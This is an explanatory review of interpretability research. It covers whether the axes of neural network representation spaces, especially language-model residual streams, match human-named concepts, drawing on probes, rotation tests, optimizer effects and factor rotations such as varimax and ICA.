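# Human-named axes and learned features in neural representation spaces

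## Spaces, axes, directions and features

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into a series of lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Each layer produces lists of a fixed length, and a list of 768 numbers marks a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Training adjusts the network to improve its outputs, and what the numbers in between come to measure is a by-product that no engineer chooses. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, have long asked whether the axes of such a space measure qualities that people have words for, such as size, sentiment or tense. If the axes don't, researchers want to know whether someone can choose, rotate or train axes that do.

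An *activation vector* is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. Each entry belongs to one *unit*. The layer's *representation space* is the space of all such vectors. An *axis* is one coordinate of any coordinate system chosen for that space, and the *native axes* are the coordinates the network uses, one per unit. A *direction* is a vector of length one, which may or may not lie along an axis.

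A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A *concept*, here, is a quality that people can name and recognise. The two need not match. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that a network may hold coherent, reusable pieces of information that have no human description, and that researchers have hardly explored them.

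### Size and danger in two dimensions

Take a layer with only two units, in a network whose inputs are animals, and suppose that it represents two features, size and danger. Size has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and danger has the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length one, and they stand at right angles to each other. An animal with size 2 and danger 1 gets two steps along the first arrow and one along the second:

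$$2 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) + 1 \times (-0.6,\ 0.8) = (1,\ 2)$$

The first unit computes 0.8 × size − 0.6 × danger, and the second computes 0.6 × size + 0.8 × danger, so neither measures size or danger alone. For an animal of size 2 and danger 1, the units have values 1 and 2. The second unit has the same value, 2.4, for an animal of size 4 and danger 0 as for one of size 0 and danger 3.

The *dot product* gets the features back. It multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, and when one of the vectors is a direction, the answer is how far the point lies along it:

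$$(1,\ 2)\cdot(0.8,\ 0.6) = 0.8 + 1.2 = 2$$

$$(1,\ 2)\cdot(-0.6,\ 0.8) = -0.6 + 1.6 = 1$$

The readings come out clean because the arrows stand at right angles, so that extra danger adds nothing to the size reading.

The two arrows also form a *basis*, a set of vectors whose multiples add up to any given point in exactly one way. The native axes form another. A *rotation* is a change of axes that keeps all distances and angles between points. Here, rotating the native axes by about 37 degrees gives the size and danger axes, and the animal's coordinates change from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The point itself has not moved, so it is still √5 from the origin.

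In this example, the arrow (0.8, 0.6) is both the vector added when size goes up by one and the vector whose dot product with the animal's position gives its size. Suppose an engineer halves the output of the first unit and doubles every later weight that multiplies it. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the animal now sits at (0.5, 2). Increasing size by one now adds (0.4, 0.6), while reading size correctly requires the dot product with (1.6, 0.6). Reading with (0.4, 0.6) would give 1.4 instead of 2. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that in general the vector one adds and the vector one reads with follow different rules when the coordinates change, and that matching them requires first fixing what counts as length and angle. "The direction of a concept" is therefore a convenient but slightly risky phrase, because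 it could refer to either vector.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Much of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. This is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez and colleagues write a standard layer, leaving out a normalisation step, as

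$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Attention moves information between token positions. The *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get a list of hidden units, passes each hidden unit through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second table to get something it can add to the stream. Unrolling the formula shows that the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added.

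An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately. This singles out the layer's native axes, making them a *privileged basis*. The residual stream has no equally obvious mechanism that singles out its coordinates.

### Probes

Researchers have to estimate a direction such as (0.8, 0.6) from data, usually with a *linear probe*. They collect activation vectors $h$ for many inputs, label each input for the concept of interest, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. They then test the probe on inputs not used to fit it. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to track what information a network represents at each layer, and found that the classes become steadily easier to separate linearly with depth.

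A probe for a grammatical category may reach high accuracy just by memorising which words belong to it. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. These tasks attach random labels to words. If the probe does as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its high accuracy is weak evidence about the representation.

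Low probe accuracy can also mislead, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong concept to probe for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on the activations of OthelloGPT, a small transformer that had learned from move records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were between 62% and 75% accurate, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A researcher who tried only the colours might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

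### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts have directions became prominent through word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a network to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news, and the network learned a vector for each word. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, *apple* minus *apples* is close to *car* minus *cars*. In the most famous example, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*.

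They tested this on 8,000 grammatical questions such as "*see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what?". The method takes the vector for *saw*, subtracts *see*, adds *return*, and picks the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. With the best vectors, it answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing. This is striking because nobody had taught the network any grammar. Later word vectors did better on some tests but not on others. Lee and colleagues cite one set, GloVe, that scored 75% on one kind of analogy test and under 30% on a larger benchmark.

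Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated the idea for neural networks in general, as two properties. Decomposability means that features which people can understand independently of one another suffice to describe the representation. Linearity means that each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and that features with values $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ produce the vector

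$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \cdots$$

The size and danger layer fits this formula by construction. The features may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, since only the step from features to vector has to be linear. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that trained networks represent features this way. One reason to expect this is that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

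*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that representations add up. The researchers gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The vectors for the first two roughly summed to the vector for the third. Across ten further examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline in the network's representation space, but not in raw pixels.

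The linear representation hypothesis remains an assumption. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some language models. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some". They count 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial share of this literature uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. They propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a given model, at a given layer and on a given set of data, so that it can be refuted.

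### Three claims

The question of whether axes can measure things that people have words for bundles together three claims:

- **Existence.** There is a direction for a named concept, so that a dot product with the activation vector measures it.
- **Coverage.** A set of named axes describes the whole space, so that the named coordinates suffice to rebuild any activation vector.
- **Use.** The model computes with those axes, so that a change to a named coordinate changes what happens downstream in the way the name predicts.

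Existence can hold even when coverage and use fail. Suppose the animal layer has a third unit, which carries a property that nobody has a word for, and the next layer takes its input from that unit alone. Our animal is now at, say, (1, 2, 5). Its dot product with (0.8, 0.6, 0) is still 2, so the size direction exists and a probe for size would score perfectly. Coverage fails because the named axes don't distinguish (1, 2, 5) from (1, 2, −5), which have the same size and danger. Use fails because raising the size from 2 to 10 moves the vector to (7.4, 6.8, 5), but the next layer still receives 5 and the output doesn't change.

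Trained networks can contain information that they don't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images, which it learned to do without error. Such a network keeps one vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector. In the last layers, a probe on the vector of a patch that contained a shape could read the total count with over 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang copied such a vector from a run on one image into a run on another image with a different count, the answer did not change. The count was present in these vectors, but the network did not use it there to produce its answer. The middle layers showed the reverse pattern. Probes read the count poorly from these patches, yet copying their vectors could change the answer from 1 to 2. The task is tiny, and copying replaces a whole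 vector rather than a single direction, so the middle-layer result does not show what carried the effect.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related experiment on language models, which split a true/false probe into learned component features and removed different sets of them. When the selection also took account of how active the features were, removing them flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features best aligned with the probe. A feature's alignment with a good probe is thus a poor guide to whether the model computes with it. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between forming a representation, which probes can test, and using it, which requires an intervention to test.

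### Polysemantic units

The second unit in the animal layer rises with both size and danger. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea through earlier work, including a well-known picture of a vision neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies. Polysemantic neurons seem to be normal in language models. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short description of each of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. The descriptions captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons (under 2%), although some of the failures may be due to bad descriptions or to neurons with no pattern at all.

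Units on the native axes can mix features even without *superposition*, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Superposition does force some units to mix, but the animal layer has only two features in two dimensions, with directions at right angles, and both its units are mixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 45-degree rotation, after which each neuron responds to both features although no information is lost. Because how mixed the units look depends on the coordinate system, a test for superposition has to examine the angles between the feature directions, which stay the same under rotation.

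Mixing has other causes. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron by chance, and that training can then strengthen the overlap even when there are enough neurons to represent the features separately. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the possibility that the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form, as the two senses of "bank" do. The computation may also require mixtures. Chan gives the example of multiplying x by y, which a small network can approximate as (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with neurons that respond to both numbers because the formula uses their sum and difference.

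A unit may also seem polysemantic because it tracks one thing that the observer does not recognise. A commenter on Chan's post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Activation along this direction rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic.

Chan still suspects that superposition causes a substantial part of the mixing in real models, and has not shown that the alternatives occur in them. Determining the cause of mixing in a given layer would require knowing the feature directions, which are usually unknown in a trained network.

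## Whether a network's own axes carry meaning

A network's native axes are the natural place to look for named qualities because researchers don't have to find them first. But they are a good place to look only if they differ from other axes. A *privileged basis* is a set of axes that the architecture or training makes different from a random rotation of them. In a layer without one, the axes are an arbitrary coordinate system, and a researcher studying individual units would learn just as much from random directions. Even when a layer has a privileged basis, the difference may be small and may not involve anything people have a word for.

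### What the architecture allows

An MLP layer's nonlinear function gives different results on different axes. Take ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and two hidden units with values 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Now describe the same point with axes turned by 45 degrees, which gives it the coordinates (√2, 0). Neither coordinate is negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and turning the axes back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In general, for a rotation $R$ that mixes the units,

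$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Rx) \neq R\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

for many vectors $x$. An engineer can reorder the hidden units, or double a unit's input and halve the weights on its output, without changing what the layer computes. Mixing the units does change it. Each hidden unit therefore has an identity of its own, although nothing stops it from being polysemantic.

The residual stream is different, because layers read from it and write to it only through tables of weights. Let $h$ be the stream, $W_{\text{in}}$ a table that reads from it, $W_{\text{out}}$ a table that writes to it, and $a$ the values a layer writes with. Pick any rotation $R$, with $R^\top$ as the opposite rotation. Throughout the network, replace $h$ with $Rh$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$. Then

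$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rh) = W_{\text{in}}h$$

$$Rh + (RW_{\text{out}})a = R(h + W_{\text{out}}a)$$

Every layer receives exactly the numbers it received before (first line), and the stream leaving the layer is the old stream, rotated (second line). The network's output stays the same. In the animal example, a layer that reads size from the point (1, 2) has weights (0.8, 0.6) and gets 2. After the rotation, the animal is at (2, 1), the weights are (1, 0), and the layer still gets 2.

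*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains what this symmetry predicts. If the architecture favours no particular axes, a strong feature should spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each, or about 3% in a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a standard transformer, only the normalisation step depends on the axes, and only slightly. In its usual form, it subtracts the average of the coordinates and rescales each of them by its own learned factor.

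### Axes that recur and axes that match a concept

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things people may mean when they call an axis special. One is that the axis *recurs*, so that separately trained networks, or a network and a brain, each have a unit that responds to the same inputs in the same way. Researchers can test this without knowing what the unit measures. The other is that the axis matches a *concept*, such as sentiment, which requires labels to test. An axis can have one property without the other, since every network in a family could have a unit with the same response pattern that nobody has a word for, and one network could have a clear sentiment unit that the others lack.

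Researchers have found single units that match concepts. De Varda and colleagues list earlier reports of units for punctuation, sentiment, singular and plural agreement, and particular programming languages. In some cases, switching the units off disrupted the behaviour they seemed to support. But a large network has so many units that a search will find some good matches almost regardless of whether its native axes are special. Testing this requires comparing the native axes with random directions in the same search.

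### Rotating a vision network

In 2017, the default view was that random directions are as meaningful as a network's own units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) quote an earlier finding that random combinations of high-level units looked as interpretable as the units themselves. On this view, meaningful directions exist throughout the space, and the units are just some of them.

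Bau and colleagues tested this by counting the concepts that individual units detect. They used a version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. Its fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each of which produces a coarse map of where in the image it responds. They compared these maps with a large image collection in which most labels (for objects, parts, materials and colours) apply to individual pixels. For each unit, they marked the places where its response was in its top 0.5%. They then divided the overlap between the marked region and a concept's labelled region by the total area the two cover. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

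A random rotation of the 256 axes cut that number by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the amount of rotation. Yet the rotated layer contains the same information as the original, since the next layer could undo the rotation and the network would classify images exactly as before. So in this layer, the match between units and concepts depended on the axes.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 80% figure. The threshold of 0.04 is lenient. For the conv5 units that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. The number of units above a threshold can also drop sharply when many scores move from just above it to just below. Finally, this convolutional layer applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so its axes are privileged from the start. The result therefore provides little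 evidence about the residual stream of a transformer.

### Oversized coordinates and the Adam optimizer

The first sign that the residual stream has special axes was Tim Dettmers's finding that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any others. By the rotation argument, no feature should concentrate on one coordinate like this. Elhage and colleagues reproduced the effect in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once over about 131,000 tokens of text.

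Another test, which does not depend on a threshold, uses *kurtosis*, a measure of how often a set of numbers contains extreme values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the entries of each feature's vector would look like draws from a bell curve. So would the entries of their sum, and the kurtosis of a token's 1,280 numbers would be about 3. In the actual model it was far higher, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

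Something must therefore break the symmetry, and Elhage and colleagues tested several possible causes. They replaced the normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike, and the extreme values remained. To check for rounding errors, they rotated this model's stream together with its weights, which barely changed its performance. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers compute in. When each layer had its own rotation, the extreme values almost vanished. Both models learned as well as the original, so transformers evidently don't need these special axes. The axes seem to be a side effect of training, tied to the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights.

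This left Adam as the main suspect. Adam is an *optimizer*, a rule that turns gradients (which show how the error changes with each weight) into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves the weights against the gradient by a fixed multiple of it. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

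$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that two weights have the gradient (12, 5), which has length 13. SGD moves against (12, 5). Adam, on its first step, divides each entry by its own size and moves against (1, 1). Now rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first of them and becomes (13, 0). SGD makes the same move as before. Adam now moves straight along the new first axis, which is the direction of (12, 5) in the old coordinates. Its path depends on which axes the weights happen to use.

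Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Adam was the cause, because they had only ruled out the alternatives. Other researchers later trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum, which treats all axes alike. The *excess kurtosis* (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. This is strong evidence that Adam was the cause in this model, but a much larger model could in principle have additional causes.

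The oversized coordinates meet the definition of a privileged basis just by having unusual values. None of this shows that they measure anything people would recognise.

### Twelve language models under rotation

De Varda and colleagues tested the residual stream for both recurrence and concepts. They used 12 models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, from six families: GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a transformer. For each sentence, they averaged the activation vectors over its tokens. They left out the first token and certain final ones because, in most of the models, the vectors for these tokens were long enough to inflate the results.

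Their method comes from *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which studied vision and hearing. To compare model A with model B, the researchers match each unit in B to the unit in A whose values correlate with it most strongly, positively or negatively, across a training set of sentences. They then compute each pair's correlation on held-out sentences and average over all the units in B. They repeat the procedure after rotating A's axes a tenth of the way towards a random rotation, then two tenths, and so on up to the full rotation. Rotation changes only the axes, so they must be responsible for any fall in the score. As an upper bound, the researchers also use gradient descent to search for the rotation of A with the best score.

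On almost every comparison, the native axes scored between random rotations and the best rotation, and they were much closer to random for models and language features. Arbitrary axes would score the same as random rotations, while axes that each lined up perfectly with something in the target would score as high as the best rotation.

To measure recurrence, the researchers compared one Pythia model with each of the others on 627 sentences. The average score was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation, a tiny drop that appeared in all 12 pairs. A second Pythia model, which differed only in its random starting point and training order, matched the first better, at 0.30, but its score fell about as much under rotation.

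To compare the models with the brain, the researchers used scans of people reading the same 627 sentences. They matched the models' units to voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, in regions that respond to language. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 in the larger of two experiments and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the voxels the researchers selected as most reliable, responses to the same sentences correlated at only about 0.1 between sessions.

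For concepts, the targets were labels and ratings. For the labels, the models had to distinguish correct from incorrect endings on made-up words, grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and true from false category statements (such as "caterpillars are insects" and "caterpillars are gems"). The ratings measured how strongly a word relates to each of six senses, and how pleasant, arousing and controllable the thing it names is.

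| Target | Native score minus randomly rotated score | Models in which native axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain, larger experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain, smaller experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

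The pattern is very consistent and would be hard to attribute to chance, but it is weak. With other models as the target, randomly rotated axes keep more than 90% of the native score. The method picks the best match out of hundreds of axes, so some random axis will usually do fairly well. Correlation also ignores the scale of a unit's values, so a coordinate gains nothing from being oversized. The native axes can therefore look extremely abnormal on a kurtosis test but only slightly special on this one.

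The best rotation did far better than the native axes, beating them in all 12 models on every target. One rotation shared by all the language features scored between 0.58 and 0.78, depending on the feature set. For a single concept, turning the axes until one lies along the most informative direction amounts to fitting a linear probe, so high scores here mostly confirm that these concepts have directions. The more interesting result is that one rotation could serve all of them, scoring within 0.015 of rotations that the researchers fitted to each task separately. But the tasks involve only 23 labels and ratings, while the smallest models have 768 coordinates. Naming 23 axes leaves hundreds unnamed, so this result falls far short of establishing coverage.

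De Varda and colleagues also fitted a linear probe for each feature and looked at how its weights were spread across the units. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in a few units with the native axes than with randomly rotated ones. The researchers suggest that this sparse code could keep different computations from interfering, though they did not test this. As with any probe, the result doesn't show which units the model itself uses.

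A network's native axes acquire their special status mostly during training. One study compared pairs of training runs for Pythia models of five sizes at 29 points in training. At the start, the gap between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end it averaged 0.014, and most of the growth came after the first fifth of training.

Adam can explain why training favours some axes, but it doesn't obviously explain why separate models should represent similar things along them. De Varda and colleagues guess that, because Adam scales the update to each weight separately, a residual coordinate might take most of its input from a few MLP units and so reflect what those units respond to. There is a reason to expect MLP units to converge across models, since the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately and so distinguishes them from arbitrary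 directions. Nobody has yet tested this proposed link between residual coordinates and MLP units.

Networks for vision and hearing seem to have much more meaningful axes than language models do. De Varda and colleagues report that in the study by Khosla and colleagues, the native axes of such networks, and of the brain's sensory areas, came much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. The large loss of detectors in AlexNet is consistent with this, though a count of detectors and an average correlation are not on the same scale. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require more sharing because one vector has to serve grammar, word meaning and reasoning at once. Part of the contrast may instead come from the choice of layer, since AlexNet's units each pass through a nonlinear function separately and residual coordinates do not. Repeating the rotation test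 on the MLP units of the same 12 language models would help to separate these explanations.

### A nearly random rotation between training runs

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that the residual-stream axes of separately trained models differ by a uniformly random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine versions of Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random starting point. The model has 512 residual coordinates. McCann ran two versions on the same text and computed the rotation $R$ that brings one version's activations as close as possible to the other's.

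McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few learned directions at a time, on one version of the model. Without rotation, it reconstructed the deeper layers of another version less accurately than always guessing the average vector. After rotation by $R$, it recovered between 85% and 99% of the variance, so the versions have much the same geometry in different orientations.

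The evidence that $R$ is random is harder to interpret. McCann measured how far $R$ is from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, by taking the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The average was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should give about 32.00. But two versions with exactly the same axes in a different order could give the same distance. Each coordinate that moves adds 2 to the sum of squares, so if all 512 moved, the distance would be √1,024, or 32. There is no reason to expect matching units to have the same position in both versions, so the measure does not distinguish a random rotation from a reordering of identical axes. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of $R$, which describe the angles through which it turns the space, with those of random rotations. This comparison has nearly the same problem, because the eigenvalues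 of a large random reordering also spread almost evenly around the unit circle.

One of McCann's tests does allow for reshuffling. The distance from $R$ to the nearest reordering of the axes was 29.6. According to McCann, searching through all reorderings brings a random matrix just as close. This rules out anything near a one-to-one match between units, but less clearly a faint tendency to match. The distance depends on the average size of the 512 entries of $R$ that the reordering picks out, here about 0.14. Raising that average by 0.01 would lower the distance only to about 29.4. Excluding an effect this small would require computing the same distance for many random rotations and comparing them closely.

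De Varda and colleagues tested models from the same Pythia family and found a gap of about 0.01 to 0.02 at the end of training. Their results are compatible with McCann's if most of the difference between training runs is a rotation but the native axes still match slightly more often than chance. The two would conflict only if the rotation were exactly random, and a test that fails to detect a departure from randomness cannot show that. McCann's data also suggest that training runs differ by more than a rotation. After rotation, the average correlation between the autoencoder features' responses to the same text in two versions of the model was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

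On either reading, a label for coordinate 17 in one model gives almost no information about coordinate 17 in another, and even the best-matching coordinate in the other model will usually be a poor substitute.

### Reading only the signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) make a more optimistic claim in *The Signs Were Always There*. Their method, Bag of Dims, keeps only the sign of each residual coordinate. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions or professions, they took 50 example words and looked for coordinates whose sign separates those words from the rest of the vocabulary. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 16% of other words scores 0.87, the average of its accuracy on animal words (90%) and on other words (84%).

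In four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the best single coordinate for a concept scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on average. For random sets of 50 words, the best score rarely exceeded 0.65. Combining all the coordinates that scored at least 0.75 separated the concept's words from other words almost perfectly. In untrained networks with the same architecture, hardly any of the concepts had a coordinate that good. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that researchers should catalogue what each dimension encodes and don't need to search for the right rotation.

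The results may well be right, but they don't support that conclusion, because the controls are random word sets, shuffled signs and untrained networks. None of these is a random rotation. Signs would carry a great deal of information on random axes too. If two vectors are $\theta$ degrees apart, the chance that they have the same sign on a randomly chosen axis is

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{180}$$

Two vectors 60 degrees apart have the same sign in about two thirds of their coordinates, and two at right angles match in about half. With 2,560 coordinates or more, as in these models, the share of matching signs is a good estimate of the angle. If the vectors for animal words cluster together, their signs will largely agree on any set of axes, so near-perfect detection from combined signs is no evidence that the native axes carry meaning. The scores for single coordinates could be evidence, but only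 if the best of several thousand rotated axes scored clearly lower.

Nalagatla and colleagues also intervened in the models. Flipping the signs that mark a concept lowered the scores the model gave to the concept's words as next tokens, by about 5 to 22 points on average, depending on the model. Flipping the same number of random coordinates had much less effect. This shows that the sign patterns affect the output, at least near the last layers, where the intervention works. But it took several hundred flipped coordinates to produce any effect, and a pattern of signs over hundreds of coordinates is itself a direction in the space, far from any single axis.

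On this reading, the sign results fit those of de Varda and colleagues, who did rotate the axes and found that concepts align only slightly better with the native ones. They also fit McCann's results, since signs can reveal a concept in every model even if the informative coordinates differ between models. The main uncertainty is model size, because de Varda and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters and all the language models in the main sign experiments were larger. Rotating the larger models' activations before taking the signs would show whether native axes become more meaningful with scale.

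## Re-describing a finished space along named axes

If a network's native axes mostly don't match concepts people have words for, a researcher can describe its space along other axes without changing the network. One way is to rotate the axes so that they have a useful statistical property, then read the words at the ends of each axis and name it. The other is to choose the names first and compute where every vector lies along each named axis. Most of this work uses word vectors, because anyone can judge an axis by reading the words at its ends.

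### Varimax and other factor rotations

Psychologists were rotating axes to make them meaningful long before anyone did this with neural networks. Park, Bak and Oh (2017) applied the technique to word vectors in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*. They illustrate it with a questionnaire for engineering students, with items on how prepared the students feel to solve problems and how interesting they find engineering. A statistical analysis of the answers gives each item a position in two dimensions. Before rotation, an item about defining a problem is at (0.759, −0.389) and "Engineering fascinates me" is at (0.669, 0.627). Both have a high first coordinate, so it's hard to tell what the first axis measures. After rotation, they are at (0.830, 0.153) and (0.158, 0.906), and the first axis clearly measures preparedness and the second interest.

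To find such a rotation for word vectors, a computer minimises a measure of complexity. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the coordinate of word $i$ on axis $j$, the measure is

$$(1-\kappa)\sum_i \sum_{j \neq l} \lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2 \;+\; \kappa \sum_j \sum_{i \neq l} \lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

The first part grows when a word has large coordinates on several axes, and the second when many words have large coordinates on the same axis. For example, a word at (√2, 0) adds nothing to the first part, but on axes turned by 45 degrees it has coordinates (1, 1) and adds 2. *Varimax*, the best-known version, sets $\kappa$ to one divided by the number of words. Parsimax gives the second part more weight.

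Park, Bak and Oh rotated 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors for 306,491 words from English Wikipedia. Skip-gram trains each word's vector to predict the words around it. Before rotation, the top words on one axis were *householder, asked, indicted, there* and *ethnic*. Afterwards, one axis had *paintings, portraits, painting, drawings* and *painter*, and another had *that, which, when, where* and *but*.

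Park, Bak and Oh scored the axes with a *word intrusion* test. In its original form, people see the top words of an axis with one outsider mixed in, such as *bigram* among *daughter, wife, sister, mother* and *son*, and try to spot it. Park, Bak and Oh replaced the human judgments with a ratio, the average distance from the intruder to the top words divided by the average distance among the top words. A ratio of 1 means the intruder fits as well as the rest. The original axes scored 1.258, varimax 1.477 and parsimax 1.596. Because the distances come from the word vectors themselves, the ratio measures whether an axis's top words cluster together in the space, not whether a person would have a name for the cluster.

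These rotations keep every distance and angle, so the vectors did exactly as well as before on word similarity and analogies.

### Independent component analysis

Varimax expresses a preference for simple descriptions. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) starts from an assumption about where the vectors come from, namely that each one is a weighted sum of features that vary independently of one another. A classic use is separating the voices of people who talk at once in a single recording. ICA has three steps:

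1. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average.
2. Whiten them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, and dividing each new coordinate by its standard deviation gives every direction a variance of 1 and leaves no two coordinates correlated.
3. Rotate the whitened vectors until the values on each axis look as unlike a bell curve as possible.

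If $X$ holds one centred vector per row, the result is $S = XAR$, where $A$ whitens and $R$ rotates.

The third step works because sums of independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Take two independent features, each of which is zero for 90% of words and otherwise equally likely to be √10 or −√10. Each has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 10. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each coordinate becomes a mixture of the two features and its kurtosis drops to 6.5, closer to the bell curve's 3. Searching for high kurtosis therefore leads back to the original features. (ICA software often uses other measures of non-Gaussianity, for the same reason.)

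ICA fails if the features follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves). The whitened cloud of points is then perfectly round, with a kurtosis of 3 at every angle, so no rotation is better than any other. ICA also assumes that the features combine linearly, and nonlinear mixtures require further assumptions.

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. *Ferrari* scored high on an axis for cars and another for Italian things, and *kurosawa* on axes for film and for Japanese things. On word intrusion, ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax and 1.13 for PCA. Whitening the vectors while staying as close as possible to the original axes scored 1.04. The comparison didn't include parsimax, which had beaten varimax in a 2017 study, so ICA may not be the best rotation on this test. Scores from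 the two studies can't be compared directly because the vectors came from different text.

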